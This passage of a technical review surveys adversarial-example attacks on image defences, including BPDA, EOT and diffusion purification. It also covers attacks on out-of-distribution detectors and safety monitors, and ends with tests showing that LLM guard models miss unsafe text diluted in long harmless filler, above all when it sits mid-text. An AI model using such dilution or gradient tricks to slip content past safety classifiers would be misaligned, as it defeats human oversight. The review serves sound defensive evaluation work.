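To get past this, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack applies the real transformation when classifying the image, but computes the gradient as if the transformation did nothing. It replaces the gradient of f(g(*x*)) with the gradient of *f* evaluated at g(*x*). This is reasonable when g(*x*) is close to *x*, as it should be for a defence that preserves the picture. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the changes add up in a useful direction and the pixel crosses its rounding boundary.

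Random transformations make the gradient noisy. Suppose that, for four possible positions of an image, the gradients for one pixel are +3, +2, 0 and −1. An attack that uses a single random position has a one-in-four chance of pushing the pixel the wrong way, while the average, +1, gives the right direction. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) estimates this average from several random samples at every step, so it doesn't need to go through all 12,528 versions of an image.

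The gradient can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a network many times in a row, because calculating it multiplies many factors together. Athalye and colleagues avoid this by using BPDA or by rewriting the problem so that the attack doesn't have to compute gradients through the repeated steps.

They applied these techniques to nine defences from one 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. The table includes the preprocessing defences that have both figures available, along with adversarial training. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, and PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image towards more probable ones.

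| Defence | Dataset | Largest change | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best transformation from Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | 1% of the image's length | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 per value | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 50% | 0% |
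| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | claim upheld | 47% |

Random resizing failed as a defense even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten randomly resized versions of an image. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the classifier less robust than adversarial training alone, because the encoding had weakened the attacks used in training. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

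In the original tests of thermometer encoding, attack images made for a different network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67 percent, while a direct attack with full knowledge of the defence reduced it only to 80 percent. A fully informed attacker could also have used the other network's images, so the direct attack was not the best one available. Comparing the two kinds of attack is one of several checks that can reveal obfuscated gradients.

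Two years later, researchers tested defences with adaptive attacks much more often, but many of the attacks were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, although each had already been tested with an adaptive attack in its original paper. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

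### Attackers who do not know the transformation

Defenders can reply that these tests assume too much, because a real attacker may never learn which transformation an operator uses. After corresponding with Guo's group, Athalye and colleagues noted that the defence may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process. Guo and colleagues' results also partly support this reply, because their transformations kept accuracy at up to 50 percent against attackers who had the classifier but not the transformation.

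An attacker's ignorance of the transformations protected feature squeezing much less. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) strengthened existing attacks that made no use of the transformations. The Carlini-Wagner attack and a variant called EAD have a setting for how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others. Xu and colleagues had tested a margin of 10. Sharma and Chen raised it to 40 on MNIST and 70 on CIFAR-10 so that the wrong label would survive some blurring and rounding. The table shows how often untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

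| Attack | Used knowledge of the transformations | MNIST success | MNIST average change | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, lead of 10 | No | 0% | 1.96 | 32% | 0.27 |
| Carlini-Wagner, lead of 40 or 70 | No | 87% | 3.59 | 100% | 2.83 |
| EAD, lead of 40 or 70 | No | 97% | 3.80 | 100% | 2.67 |
| He and colleagues' attack | Yes | 100% | 4.76 | 100% | 0.60 |

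On CIFAR-10, the uninformed attacks needed changes more than four times as large as those of He and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and detectors differed, but it suggests that keeping a defense secret makes attacks more noticeable without preventing them. Sharma and Chen thought most of their altered images still looked close to the originals. A third attack, which limits the change to each pixel value, also reached a 100 percent success rate on both datasets. It needed a limit of only 0.07 on CIFAR-10 but 0.9 on MNIST, where the distortion was obvious.

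An attacker can also develop images against one defence and use them on another. He et al. made attack images for each of three other detectors and tried them on the remaining two. Depending on the pair of detectors, 18 to 96 percent of the images fooled the one they weren't designed for.

Xu and colleagues also varied the cut-off of their 1-bit filter at random, because fresh random choices are easier to keep secret. This lowered the adaptive attack's success rate on MNIST from 68 to 17 percent. An attack that allowed for three cut-offs at once succeeded 46.5 percent of the time, though its changes to the images were larger and more noticeable. Both tests let the attacker change pixels without limit.

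### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a generative network trained to remove noise from images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) uses one in a preprocessing defence called DiffPure. DiffPure adds random noise meant to mask the attacker's changes, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step before passing the image to the classifier.

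The amount of noise involves a trade-off, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains. With too little, the attacker's changes survive, and with too much, the content of the picture disappears. In the usual form of the process, the noisy image is

√α · *x* + √(1 − α) · *z*,

where *x* is the original image, *z* is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per value, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the process continues. Suppose α is 0.9 and an attacker has changed every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03. The change shrinks to 0.028 per value, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, so at any single pixel the noise is eleven times as large. But the attacker's changes act together across 3,072 values and have a combined length of 1.58. This is five times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction.

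The noisy image therefore still contains clear evidence of the attack, and whether the attack affects the outcome depends on how the diffusion model and classifier process the image. Reducing the attack to one standard deviation would require noise whose own standard deviation, relative to the picture, exceeded the full range from black to white.

Even perfect purification might not prevent misclassification. Athalye and colleagues showed this with an earlier purifier, Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the most similar one that its generative model can produce. They found images that the model could produce and that closely resembled real digits, but that the classifier still got wrong. A perfect purifier of this kind would leave those images unchanged. The actual purifier was imperfect and altered them, so Athalye and colleagues used a different attack, which succeeded 45 percent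 of the time.

DiffPure's original evaluation covered CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of celebrity portraits. The attacks were AutoAttack (a standard collection), one that shifts pixels slightly, and a combination of BPDA and EOT. DiffPure largely outperformed earlier defences in these tests, but its designers acknowledged that it was too slow for real-time use and did not protect against changes in colour.

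Diffusion purification is hard to attack for all the reasons Athalye and colleagues described. Its noise is random, and an exact gradient has to pass through the denoising network many times, which takes a lot of memory and may make the gradient vanish or explode. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that earlier automated attacks failed because of these problems, but that an attack designed to handle them succeeded.

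### Purification and adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

More recent papers support the view that early tests of diffusion purification were too lenient. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a comprehensive evaluation that found researchers had overestimated the gains in robustness. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes purification defences as particularly vulnerable to adaptive attacks that compute gradients accurately, and proposes a way to compute exact gradients with less memory.

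The choice of gradient matters because BPDA, which assumes that the purifier leaves the image unchanged, no longer works well against diffusion models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how different purifiers change clean images. BPDA's assumption is nearly correct for JPEG compression and simple filters, which barely alter the image, but not for diffusion models, which alter even clean images substantially. The paper also found that purifiers rarely restore the original image, and more often smooth the attacker's changes into something less harmful.

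Some researchers still test with BPDA because exact gradients take too much computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA to test a defence that cleans sound recordings, and leaves a slower purifier out of the adaptive test. If BPDA is as weak against audio purifiers as against image purifiers, such a test could make a defence look stronger than it is.

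*Keep It Real* (2025) gives an idea of how much computing it takes to attack a purifier. One attack, which trained a separate network to imitate the purifier, took about 2,000 GPU hours, and its developers stopped after a limited test on 100 images. A second attack succeeded with two GPUs in two days, starting from 64 correctly classified images, or about 1.5 GPU hours per image. Needing that much computing might deter an attacker who wants thousands of images, but not one who wants a single image. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that a defence isn't more robust merely because attacks on it take longer. The purifier's randomness complicated the measurements because it sometimes caused errors on images that the classifier had previously got right.

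An attack can miss the worst case even when its gradients are exact. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on images of web pages that AI agents use to make decisions. Its attack computes gradients through every denoising step and averages them over random noise. When the researchers ran it for longer on 20 pages and added another attack, accuracy fell by a further 2.5 percentage points for one purifier and 15 for another. The first run had overstated the second purifier's robustness, but with so few pages, the true difference could be between 2.5 and 30 points.

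They also allowed changes of up to 128/255 per value on ten pages, and accuracy was still 30 percent for one purifier and 35 percent for the other. Changes of that size can turn any page uniformly grey, which leaves the classifier nothing to base a decision on. The remaining accuracy must come from guessing or from an attack that failed to find the best change.

*NADD* (2026) proposes a new purifier that aims to better balance removing an attack with preserving the picture. The paper identifies this balance as the main limit on existing methods when attacks become stronger.

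The evidence for adversarial training is stronger. RobustBench, a public benchmark, runs AutoAttack on submitted classifiers and restricts entry to keep out defences that only obstruct gradients. In May 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party page, listed three RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 under attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Two models from 2023 had accuracies of 71.1 and 70.7 percent, and one from 2021 had 66.1 percent. The list is short and may omit better models.

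The top figure compares with 47 percent for adversarial training in the 2018 tests, which used practically the same limit but different attacks. The classifier still gets 29 percent of images wrong when an attacker can change each value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues noted that classifiers trained against small changes to every pixel gained only limited robustness to attacks that measured the size of a change differently.

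## Experiments on out-of-distribution detectors under attack

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to recognise inputs that the classifier should not label, whereas purification is meant to repair an attacked image so that the classifier can label it. On unaltered images, the best detectors separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly. Changing each pixel value by a few brightness steps can reduce their performance to chance or make them rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones.

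### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the largest value of e^(z_k)/Σ_j e^(z_j) over all classes, where z_k is the logit of class *k*. A low value marks an input as unfamiliar.

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it ignores their overall size. The energy score keeps this information. It is

E = −T · ln(the sum of e^(z_k/T) over all classes),

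where T is a temperature, often set to 1, and a high energy marks an input as unfamiliar. Logits of 3 and 1 give the same softmax confidence as logits of 10 and 8, namely 0.88. Their energies are −3.13 and −10.13, so the second input looks much more familiar. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, describe energy as stronger than MSP in many large-scale settings. But logits can also grow very large far from the training data, and energy may then make an extreme input look familiar.

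The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's last hidden features, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits. Developers calculate the average features μ_k of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those averages. For an input with features *h*, the score is the smallest value over all classes of

(*h* − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ_k).

This counts a deviation more heavily if the feature normally varies little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds about 0.06 to the score if it is in the first feature and 25 if it is in the second.

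Before scoring, ReAct caps each activation in the last hidden layer at a fixed limit *c*, because unusually large activations are more common on unfamiliar inputs. Salehi and colleagues note that it works with several scores but uses energy by default. Suppose a logit is the sum of three activations. An ordinary image produces 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for a logit of 2.4, and an unfamiliar one produces 0.4, 0.9 and 9, for a logit of 10.3. With *c* = 1, the unfamiliar image's logit falls to 2.3, just below the ordinary image's.

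After a ReLU, clipping keeps every activation between 0 and *c*, which also bounds the logits. This limits the effect of an extremely large input, but an attacker can still raise activations without exceeding *c*. Raising the unfamiliar image's first activation from 0.4 to 0.9, still below *c*, would increase its logit after clipping from 2.3 to 2.8, above the ordinary image's 2.4.

### Unfamiliar images and images made to look familiar

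A photograph of a street is out of distribution for a classifier of handwritten digits, but nobody chose its pixels to deceive the detector. An attacker can start from that photograph and search for a slightly altered version that the detector scores as in-distribution. An attacker can also alter an image of a digit until the detector wrongly flags it.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, it moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that changes the detector's score as the attacker wants. It then limits each value's total change from the original to ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one step and is usually weaker.

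Attacks can push the AUROC far below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.03 means that the detector scores an attacked unfamiliar image as more familiar than a randomly chosen in-distribution one 97 percent of the time. Reversing the detector's verdicts would not help, because it would then misclassify unattacked images, and the attacker could reverse the attack too.

### Training on noise and on worst-case noise

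Hein and colleagues showed the difference with random noise. They made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixel values at random, then blurred them and restored the contrast. They made adversarial noise by changing each pixel value by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to maximize the classifier's confidence. The altered images still looked like noise.

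The experiments compared three ways of training a classifier. The first used only ordinary images. The second filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised high confidence on them. The third also used noise images, but searched within a distance of 0.3 of each one for the version the classifier was most confident about, and penalised the confidence on that version. This search took 40 steps, and the final test used a stronger attack with 200 steps.

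The table gives the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from other images by softmax confidence.

| Other images | Ordinary training | Training on plain noise | Training on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| ImageNet photographs without similar classes | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.859 |
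| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |

Training the classifier on plain noise gave no protection against adversarial noise. Its average confidence was 10 percent on plain noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, but 98.5 percent on adversarial noise. It had learned to assign low confidence to the noise images themselves but still assigned high confidence to images close to them. Worst-case training lowered average confidence on adversarial noise to 11.2 percent.

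This protection did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the test error was 8.87 percent with ordinary training and 8.44 percent with worst-case noise. On three other datasets, the error changed by less than half a percentage point. On MNIST, the simplest dataset, training with plain noise already gave an AUROC of 0.998 on adversarial noise, so worst-case training could add little.

The near-perfect score of 0.999 comes from a narrow test, in which Hein and colleagues generated the test noise in the same way as the training noise and allowed the attacker the same change of 0.3. For the real images in the other rows, the training helped with house numbers, which look quite different from CIFAR-10 photographs, but did almost nothing for CIFAR-100, ImageNet or the classrooms.

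### Attacks on published detectors

Real images are a harder test, because a detector can't learn to reject them all. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors on eight collections of unfamiliar images, including digits, birds, flowers and places. The attack targeted the detector's score and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. For most detectors, the attack used ten steps of 2/255 each.

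The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10. The first two detectors use a vision transformer, a large image classifier, with no special defence. OpenMax scores inputs by adjusting the logits to leave some probability for unknown classes. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) is a variant of adversarial training that loses less accuracy on unattacked images. ALOE also trains on attacked versions of unrelated images, teaching the network to give every class equal probability on them.

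| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, MSP | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Adversarial training, MSP | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ALOE, MSP | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
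| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the most accurate detector without an attack but among the worst under attack. It resisted attempts to pass off unfamiliar images as familiar better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) did, but attackers could much more easily make it flag familiar images as unfamiliar.

Every earlier detector fell below chance when the attack altered both familiar and unfamiliar images. This is the harshest test because it effectively doubles the attacker's budget, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider attacks on one kind of image more reasonable in practice. When only one kind was attacked, the best adversarially trained detectors stayed above chance, but not by enough to be dependable. Halving the permitted change to 4/255 raised HAT's scores to 0.729 and 0.741, but the undefended Mahalanobis detector still reached only 0.260 when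 familiar images were attacked.

Some of these detectors had looked robust because their designers attacked the wrong part of the system. The original evaluation of OSAD, a defence that combines adversarial training with denoising, attacked its classifier and measured whether its detector still worked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that test and found an AUROC of 0.813, only slightly below the 0.827 measured without an attack. When they attacked the detector directly, the AUROC fell to 0.544. Another defence, ATOM, was designed to protect only against altered unfamiliar images, and its AUROC fell from 0.983 to 0.156 when the attack altered familiar ones.

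ATD, the last detector in the table, is the paper's own proposal. An adversarially trained network first turns each image into features. A generator then learns to produce fake features that pass as familiar, while a discriminator learns to reject them. The discriminator also trains on worst-case versions of familiar images and of food photographs, which stand in for unfamiliar images.

ATD was tested with 100 attack steps, and its competitors with only ten. AutoAttack gave nearly the same results, with AUROCs of 0.834 and 0.861 for attacks on one kind of image. Attacks developed on other detectors worked less well than direct ones, which is some evidence against obfuscated gradients. These checks make ATD's robustness more credible than that of the earlier defences. All the checks used changes of at most 8/255, so they don't show how ATD would respond to a saturated image.

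### Ordinary shifts without an attacker

Comparing results under attack with results on ordinary images can make detection without an attack look better than it is. OpenOOD, a public benchmark, divides unfamiliar images into near ones, which resemble the training images but show different things, and far ones, which also look different. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) followed the OpenOOD protocol to test its own detector, ROSS, on an ImageNet classifier.

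On unaltered images, ROSS had an AUROC of 0.913 for iNaturalist, a far collection of plants and animals. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 30 percent of the unfamiliar ones. For SSB-hard, a near collection, the AUROC was 0.717, and ROSS wrongly accepted 77 percent of the images at the same threshold.

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets covering new classes, noise, sensor failures, changes in conditions and adversarial attacks. One monitor reconstructs each image and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. Another raises an alarm when the network's activations fall outside a box enclosing the values seen in training. The third, ODIN, divides the logits by a large temperature and slightly alters the image to raise the network's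 confidence, which tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

Each monitor had a fixed threshold, so Ferreira and colleagues could score its actual decisions. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every decision is right, 0 for random decisions and −1 if every decision is wrong. The message detector in the opening example, with 80 percent recall and a 2 percent false positive rate, would have an MCC of 0.47.

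| Test | Reconstruction | Activation box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs against Belgian ones | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 against German traffic signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German signs in heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| German signs in thick fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| German signs attacked with FGSM | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 attacked with FGSM | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |

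Although the attacks targeted only the classifier, the monitors mostly did little better than guessing. On the attacked traffic signs, the activation box raised an alarm for every image, including the unaltered ones. Ordinary changes in the weather could be just as hard to detect, and a monitor that did well on one kind could fail on another. For example, reconstruction worked well in snow but did worse than chance in fog.

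The monitors also cancelled correct decisions. On ordinary traffic signs, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96. When a monitor could cancel its decisions, the MCC fell to between 0.50 and 0.64, depending on the monitor.

Part of the poor performance may come from the thresholds. ODIN used a temperature of 1,000, which pushes every confidence close to one divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, the highest confidence can't be below 0.1, and Ferreira and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1007, the lowest value they found on training images. A tiny error in such a threshold can change most of the detector's decisions. The classifier was also a small network of about 100,000 parameters, so the benchmark shows the risk of deploying a score with a poorly chosen threshold better than it shows what current detectors can do.

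### Newer detectors and the direction of attack

More recent detectors try to become robust without retraining the classifier. ROSS makes 25 noisy copies of an image and calculates an ordinary familiarity score for each. It takes the median, M, and measures instability by the median distance of the scores from M, called D. If S is the value that 95 percent of familiar images exceed, the final score is

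min(S, M) + max(0, M − S) · (1 + λ/D),

where λ sets the size of the bonus for stability. Suppose S is 0.6, M is 0.8 and λ is 0.05. If D is 0.05, the final score is 1.0, and if D is 0.01, it rises to 1.8. An image with a median of 0.5 gets no bonus, however stable its scores are.

The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 when an attacker alters the unfamiliar images. PRO, an earlier method, gives each image the lowest familiarity score it finds among nearby versions of that image. Here both PRO and ROSS build on GEN, which measures how evenly the softmax spreads probability over the classes.

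| Score | Change up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.038 |
| Energy | 0.552 | 0.229 | 0.032 |
| PRO | 0.730 | 0.413 | 0.105 |
| ROSS | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.543 |

ROSS is a large improvement over the others, but 0.543 is close to chance. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, it also accepted 88 percent of the attacked ones. With a quarter of the usual added noise, its AUROC rose from 0.847 to 0.912 without an attack but fell to 0.189 under the strongest attack. With two and a half times the usual noise, ROSS scored only 0.588 without an attack and 0.505 with one.

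Stoica and colleagues also found that a defence can help against one direction of attack while weakening the detector against the other. On CIFAR-100, with changes of up to 4/255, they added PRO to a score based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundary. PRO raised the AUROC from 0.329 to 0.388 when the attacker altered familiar images, but lowered it from 0.304 to 0.284 when the attacker altered unfamiliar ones. ROSS reached 0.571 and 0.585 in the same tests.

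The main attacks on ROSS followed the gradient of the underlying score, not that of ROSS itself. In a smaller adaptive test, Stoica and colleagues averaged gradients over random noise, as in Expectation over Transformation. This attack was weaker than the ordinary one and left the AUROC about 3 points higher. They explain that the averaged gradients are noisier and the underlying score gives a more precise direction. An informed attacker could still choose the stronger of the two attacks or look for a third, so the figures in the table are best read as upper limits on ROSS's robustness.

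Another option is to retrain the classifier. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares score distributions for CIFAR-10 and a collection of similar photographs. Under FGSM, the two distributions merged for two other detectors but stayed apart for the paper's own method. FGSM is a weak test, however, and under another attack, a version of the method trained with PGD gave familiar and unfamiliar images overlapping scores.

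### Vision-language models and text

CLIP and similar vision-language models are trained to map an image and its description to nearby vectors. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a ship" and picks the closest. An OOD detector can use the highest similarity as a sign of how familiar the image is, or add phrases for things outside the known classes and check whether the image matches those better.

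Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, warn that an attacked image can still produce plausible similarities and a confident prediction. Their detector therefore compares each image with a bank of general phrases separate from the class names. It measures how the similarities are spread over seven categories, whether related phrases produce similar responses, how far the responses are from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly transformed. A small network uses these measurements to classify the image as attacked or clean.

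The detector kept substantial performance on kinds of attack left out of its training. In the main tests, the attacker had full access to the vision-language model but tried only to change its classification. Vashagh and Razavi-Far separately examined attacks on the detector itself, which are more relevant to an attacker who knows about the detector.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes a detector that isn't trained on attacks. It uses several phrases because each proved sensitive to different attacks. This variety makes the detector less likely to miss an unknown attack, though an attacker who knows the phrases can try to keep the responses to all of them normal at once.

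Text detectors have to be tested separately from image detectors. MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance can score a text classifier's inputs too, but an attacker can't shift a word by 8/255 as they can a pixel. They have to replace, remove or add whole words, so we can't infer much from the robustness figures for images about how many word changes would mislead a text detector.

### OOD detection as a general defence

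A detector of unfamiliar inputs might catch attacked images without knowing the attack in advance, if those images lie outside the region that natural images occupy. Hein and colleagues tested this. They changed each pixel value in CIFAR-10 test images by up to 0.1 to make the classifier mislabel them, then tried to tell the altered images from the originals by softmax confidence. With ordinary training, the AUROC was 0.034. The attack had made the classifier very confident in the wrong label, so it defeated the detector as a side effect.

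Training on worst-case noise raised the AUROC to 0.512 on CIFAR-10, which is about chance, and to 0.778 on images of house numbers. The detector improved even though its training included no attacked photographs, but not by enough to serve as a defence.

Success at robust OOD detection can also make a detector less useful for flagging attacks. An attacked picture of a cat still shows a cat, so Azizmalayeri and colleagues want a robust OOD detector to keep treating it as familiar. Their AUROC for attacks on familiar images, 0.837 for ATD, is higher when the detector does so. A detector meant to stop attacks should reject the same picture. If a robust OOD detector accepts it, the classifier still has to label it correctly.

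The best reply is that earlier detectors relied on a single signal, while an attack that hides one signal may disturb another. Gursoy and Mansard built TriScore on this idea. It combines three scores from an unmodified classifier:

- **Energy**, calculated after subtracting each class's average logit on ordinary images, so that classes with habitually large logits don't distort it.
- **Fragility**, which compares the winning logit's lead over the next four with how quickly that lead changes when the internal features change. With a lead of 4, a rate of 2 puts the tipping point about 2 units away, and a rate of 8 puts it only 0.5 away.
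- **Consistency**, which measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped.

TriScore puts the three scores on a common scale and gives more weight to any that goes beyond its usual range on ordinary images. Gursoy and Mansard compared it with 15 other detectors on four ImageNet classifiers, using ten kinds of attack. TriScore had the best average AUROC on all four classifiers and the best result in 27 of the 40 combinations of attack and classifier. Several strong competitors fell close to chance on at least one classifier, and which ones did so varied by classifier, which supports the claim that different signals fail under different conditions.

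Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge that the attacks in this comparison targeted only the classifier, and they claim no certified protection. OSAD's detector also held up against attacks on its classifier, but it lost most of its advantage over chance when attacks targeted the detector itself. The consistency score resembles feature squeezing, which an informed attack defeated on every image tested. Both methods miss a uniformly white image. The consistency score does so because mirroring and cropping leave the image unchanged, so the other two scores would have to catch it.

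An attacker who knows about TriScore has to fool the classifier and satisfy three more conditions, which may require larger or more noticeable changes. Adaptive tests are needed to measure how much larger. Tramèr's theorem is a reason not to expect too much from such detectors, because one that reliably rejected every harmful small change could be turned into a classifier robust to changes half as large. Combined OOD scores are therefore a reasonable way to catch attackers who don't know about the detector, but they don't remove the need for a robust classifier.

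## Experiments on long text and safety classifiers

Guard models miss far more harmful text when harmless text surrounds it. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published tests of 13 open guard models. Average recall fell from 73 percent in texts of 256 words to 23 percent in texts of 32,768 words. Checking the text in segments restored much of the lost recall but caused more false alarms. Other defenses, such as length caps, perplexity filters and paraphrasing, stop some attacks but do little against harmful requests written in ordinary, fluent language.

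### Recall from 256 to 32,768 words

Chen and colleagues collected about 15,200 user prompts and model answers, already labelled safe or unsafe, from 17 public test sets. They placed each sample among passages from English Wikipedia to make texts of eight lengths, each twice as long as the one before. The sample could be at the start, the end or one of three points in between. To keep the filler harmless, they ran every passage through several guard models and discarded it if any model flagged it.

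The table shows recall of unsafe text for six of the models. The mean covers 15 sets of results, because two models have a "controversial" category that can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
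| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% |

Chen and colleagues call the decline monotonic, which is true of the mean but not of every model. NemotronGuard V2 reached its lowest recall in this table at 4,096 words and then partly recovered, and two other models improved slightly between the last two lengths.

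Model size does not explain which guards kept detecting unsafe text as length increased. PolyGuard, with 7 billion parameters, caught half of the unsafe samples at the greatest length, while Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, caught 7 percent. Reasoning before the verdict didn't reliably prevent the decline either. Of the three guards that reason first, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost 15 points, but the other two lost 44 and 63. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports similar variation in conversations, where two of seven monitors lost up to 39 points between 2 and 64 turns and the other five held steady or improved.

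Recall of safe text rose in 11 of the 15 sets of results, because the guards called more texts of every kind safe. ShieldGemma reached 100 percent by calling every long text safe. Recall fell in the other four sets because the models often produced output that didn't follow the required format, so the average across all 15 changed by only about one point. At the greatest length, between 6.5 and 39.7 percent of these four sets' outputs were malformed, and Chen and colleagues counted each one as an error. WildGuard had the most malformed outputs, so its 0.1 percent recall of unsafe text may understate the protection it would give in a system that blocks text whenever the guard's output is malformed.

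The guards also had the highest recall when the unsafe sample was at the start or end of the text. For prompts, the gap in recall between the ends and the middle grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words. An attacker can put unsafe content in the middle, so recall averaged over all positions understates the risk.

The topic of the filler mattered less. Recall was 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on the same topic as the sample than when it was random. Chen and colleagues also tested six of the guards with other kinds of filler, and recall fell by 41 points with chat conversations, 35 with program code and 33 with Chinese text.

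### Dilution and length

To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues filled a second set of texts with copies of the unsafe sample instead of Wikipedia passages, so the texts grew longer without diluting the unsafe content.

Recall across the 13 models, each counted once and in its strict mode if it has one, fell from 76 to 25 percent with harmless filler and from 85 to 68 percent with copies. Length alone therefore seems to lower recall by about 18 points, and length and dilution together by 51. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 18-point loss comes from context-window limits and text positions beyond those the models saw in training.

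The comparison probably understates the effect of length. A text with a hundred copies of a harmful request gives the guard a hundred chances to detect it, which may offset some of that effect. But dilution is still the more likely cause of most of the loss in detection. The guards caught 74 percent of prompts when the unsafe sample made up at least half of the text, and 32 percent when it made up less than half a percent.

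### From attention to decision

A guard model's verdict comes from the last token of its input, which gathers information from the rest of the text through attention. In six guards, as described earlier, the share of this attention that went to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value as texts got longer, but the share rose in the texts made of copies.

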